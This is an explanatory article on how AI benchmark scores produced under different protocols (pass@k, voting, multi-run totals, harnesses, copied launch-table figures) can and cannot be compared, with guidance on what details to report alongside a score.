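When Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it reported two scores on SWE-bench Verified, 62.3% and 70.3%. For the higher score, the model made several attempts at each issue. The system then discarded patches that broke the project's visible tests and used a scoring model to pick one of the rest. The selection did not use the hidden tests that decide the score, so 70.3% is also a completion score. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's 56% on SWE-bench Lite with 250 attempts is a different kind of score, because the evaluation used the hidden tests to identify the successes.

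Anthropic's higher score also covers only the 489 tasks that ran on the company's infrastructure, while the lower one covers all 500. On the same 489 tasks, the single-attempt score was 63.7%, so selection added 6.6 points and leaving out 11 tasks added the other 1.4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 62.3% is the score comparable with those of models that had one attempt at all 500 tasks.

### Problems solved by any model in any run

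Some scores combine the results of many models. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) reported three figures for the 290 private problems in the benchmark's first three tiers. The best single run by any model solved 29% of them. GPT-5 solved 46% in at least one of 32 runs. All the models Epoch AI had tested solved 57% between them, over a total of 127 runs.

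Only the first figure describes what someone gets by asking a model once. To get 57%, a user would have to know which model and which run to trust on each problem. Adding runs can raise the total but never lower it, so it partly measures how many runs there were. Epoch AI points out that lucky guesses add almost nothing to it, because FrontierMath answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions.

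Epoch AI used the total to estimate which problems current models could solve at all. Doubling the number of GPT-5 runs added 5.4 points when going from one run to two, but only 1.5 points when going from 16 to 32. Another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems produced no solution. Epoch AI estimated that the share of problems solved would level off below 50% with repeated runs of GPT-5, and below 70% with repeated runs of all the models. Readers can also use the record to tell whether a later model solves new problems or is more reliable on problems that others had sometimes solved.

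The runs in such a total can follow different protocols. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, and it was the only model with a web search tool. GPT-5's 32 runs added only one problem that no other model had solved. On a single run, ChatGPT Agent scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 29%, but over 16 runs ChatGPT Agent reached 49% and GPT-5 reached 45%.

The label pass@k can also hide such differences. On the benchmark's hardest tier, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in OpenAI's web app and six through the API. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the eight problems solved in at least one run as a pass@2 of 17%. This doesn't fit the definition of pass@k, which requires samples from the same distribution, because the two runs used different set-ups.

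### Launch tables in 2026

Four companies released major models in the first week of September 2026, each with a table comparing its model with rivals. Marie (2026) traced the sources of these numbers in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the companies reported 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. No one had run the four models in one experiment, so these scores do not establish a ranking.

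Google and Meta tested their own models and took many of their rivals' scores from public leaderboards or the rivals' announcements. OpenAI's table repeats whole groups of numbers from Anthropic's, which Marie takes as strong evidence of copying. Copying is harmless if the protocols match, but in these tables they sometimes differed.

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
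| Claude Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4 | 68.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, AutomationBench | 26.9 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AutomationBench | 19.6 | 46.7 |

Opus 5 beats GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench in both Anthropic's table and Meta's. But comparing the Opus 5 score from Anthropic's table with the GPT-5.6 Sol score from Meta's would put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead by 20 points. No fixed adjustment would reconcile the two tables, because Meta's figures are higher than Anthropic's on one benchmark and lower on the other.

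Marie suggests that the causes include different benchmark versions, tools, budgets, scoring rules and harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its instructions and tools, manages its memory and controls when it may retry. In one earlier experiment, a better harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points. An agent's score therefore measures the model and the harness together. Marie also points out that companies may tune the harness carefully for a new model while reporting scores for its rivals that are older or were obtained at lower settings.

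Benchmarks with nearly the same name can have different scoring rules. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of AutomationBench, in which a task earns no credit if the agent breaks a safety rule while completing it. A version that ignored such violations would give higher scores.

### What can be converted

A published score usually determines only a range for the score under another protocol. The table lists these ranges for some of the cases above.

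| Published score | Score wanted | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on FrontierMath, one attempt: 29% | Any success in 32 attempts | 29% to almost 100% (measured: 46%) |
| o3-mini on AIME 2025, one attempt: 86.6% | Vote over very many attempts | 73% to 100% |
| Grok 3 on AIME 2025, one attempt: 77.3% | Vote over very many attempts | 55% to 100% (measured with 64: 93.3%) |
| DualGeoSolver on GeoQA, no guessing: 65.2% | Random guess when there is no result | 68.3% on average |
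| EAGLE on GeoQA, with options: 67.1% | Completion | probably no more than 67.1% |

The first row uses the limits that pass@1 sets on pass@k. The range for a vote comes from a similar argument. A vote over very many attempts is right on every problem where the solver succeeds more than half the time. If a share F of the problems is of this kind, the average success rate can be at most F + (1 − F)/2, because the solver succeeds at most half the time on the rest. Therefore

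F ≥ 2 × pass@1 − 1.

For o3-mini, this gives at least 73.2%. The upper limit is 100%, since a vote can produce the right answer even when most attempts are wrong. Grok 3's 93.3% falls inside o3-mini's range, so we can't tell from the published scores which model would have scored higher if voting had been used for both.

Only the fourth row gives a single figure, which is possible because Xiao and colleagues published the share of problems with no result. The reverse conversion, from a score with guesses to one without, depends on whether the solver guessed at random. The last row is not a strict limit, because a language model that sees the options may choose a wrong one on a question it would have answered correctly without them.

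A range can still settle a comparison if it is entirely above or below the other score. If a solver leads with a single attempt over a rival that used several, its lead holds despite the mismatch. If the mismatch favours the leader, the order is uncertain, as it was when Inter-GPS led PGPSNet on completion but trailed it on choice.

### Rerunning under one protocol

A score is an average, so it does not show how a solver's successes are spread over the problems, how often its wrong answers agree, or how often they match one of the answer options. The solver's score under another protocol depends on these details, so the only way to fully compare solvers scored under different protocols is to run them again on the same problems under the same rules.

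Xiao and colleagues reran the specialised solvers in their table after noticing that the software version affected results. SCA-GPS scored 63.7% in the rerun, compared with 64.1% in its own paper. Because SCA-GPS and DualGeoSolver had answered the same problems, they could also use a paired comparison to test DualGeoSolver's 1.5-point lead, which was statistically significant.

Publishing every candidate answer makes some reruns unnecessary. With 64 stored samples per problem, anyone can calculate the average accuracy, the result of a vote and pass@k up to 64. They can also rescore the answers with a different fallback rule or numerical tolerance. They would still need to rerun the solver to see what it does with the options in its prompt, a different tool or a larger budget.

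A rerun can also be unfair if the person doing it sets up a rival's model badly. Marie notes that quoting a published score can be better than rerunning a competitor in an unfamiliar or poorly tuned set-up, if the source is clear and the protocol is the same. Running every model in one harness shows which model does best in that harness. Letting each developer use its own harness, with the same limit on time or cost, shows which complete system is best. Both tests are reasonable, but a table should not mix their results.

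Scores from different computing budgets also need to be compared with care. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath with the standard limit of 100,000 tokens and 29% with ten times as many. It had exceeded the smaller limit on only 3% of problems, so some of the difference may be chance. A second run at each limit would help separate chance from the effect of the larger limit.

### Which score to report

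The right score depends on what happens to the solver's answers after it produces them.

| Use | Main score | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| A user sees one answer | Completion accuracy, averaged over runs if the solver samples at random | Wrong answers and abstentions as separate counts |
| A user or a program can check answers | Pass@k, or top-k accuracy for a ranked list | How reliable the check is, and completion accuracy |
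| A multiple-choice examination | Choice accuracy | The fallback rule, and accuracy without options where the questions allow it |
| An agent acts without supervision | Pass^k, or Cover@τ for a stated tolerance | Pass@1 and the harm that failures cause |

The value of k should match the use. For example, k could be three for a coding tool that shows three suggestions, or 50 for an agent that handles 50 similar requests before anyone reviews its work.

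Completion accuracy or pass@1 is always worth including. Most other papers report one of them, so it gives readers the best chance of a fair comparison. If the solver writes programs, program accuracy or a test on changed inputs shows whether its right answers come from sound methods.

### What to publish with a score

Artificial Analysis uses one row for each of the nine tests in its main index, listing the number of questions and repeats, the type of answer, the scoring rule and the use of tools. This answers most of the seven questions, but short labels can still be unclear. For example, the scoring rule for one test with 100 tasks and five repeats is "All-pass". This could mean that all five repeats must succeed, but it probably means that an answer must meet every item on the grading checklist.

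A reader needs at least the following details to compare a score with others:

- the solver's version and settings, including temperature and reasoning effort
- the version of the benchmark, the number of problems and any that the scorer left out
- the inputs, including human annotations and whether the solver saw the options
- the number of candidates per problem and how the solver generated them
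- the rule that picked the answer, and whether it used the options or the reference
- the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and problems with no result, and how the score treats the last group
- the answer check, including any tolerance, test suite or judging model
- the tools, the harness and the limits on tokens, time or cost
- the number of runs and the margin of error
- the source of every score copied from elsewhere, with any known difference in protocol

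These details fit in a few lines. Here is an example for an invented solver with invented results:

> Solver A 2.1 reached 64.0% completion accuracy on the full PGPS9K test set of 1,000 problems (95% interval 61.0–67.0%). It got 640 right and 270 wrong, and the 90 problems with no result counted as wrong. The solver received raw diagrams and text without the answer options, used no external tools, and had 60 seconds per problem. The score comes from one run and uses the first program that ran among ten from beam search, with answers within 1% of the reference counted as right. On the same ten programs, choice accuracy was 72.5%, skipping values that matched no option and never guessing. Top-3 accuracy was 79.0%, with crashed programs keeping their places.
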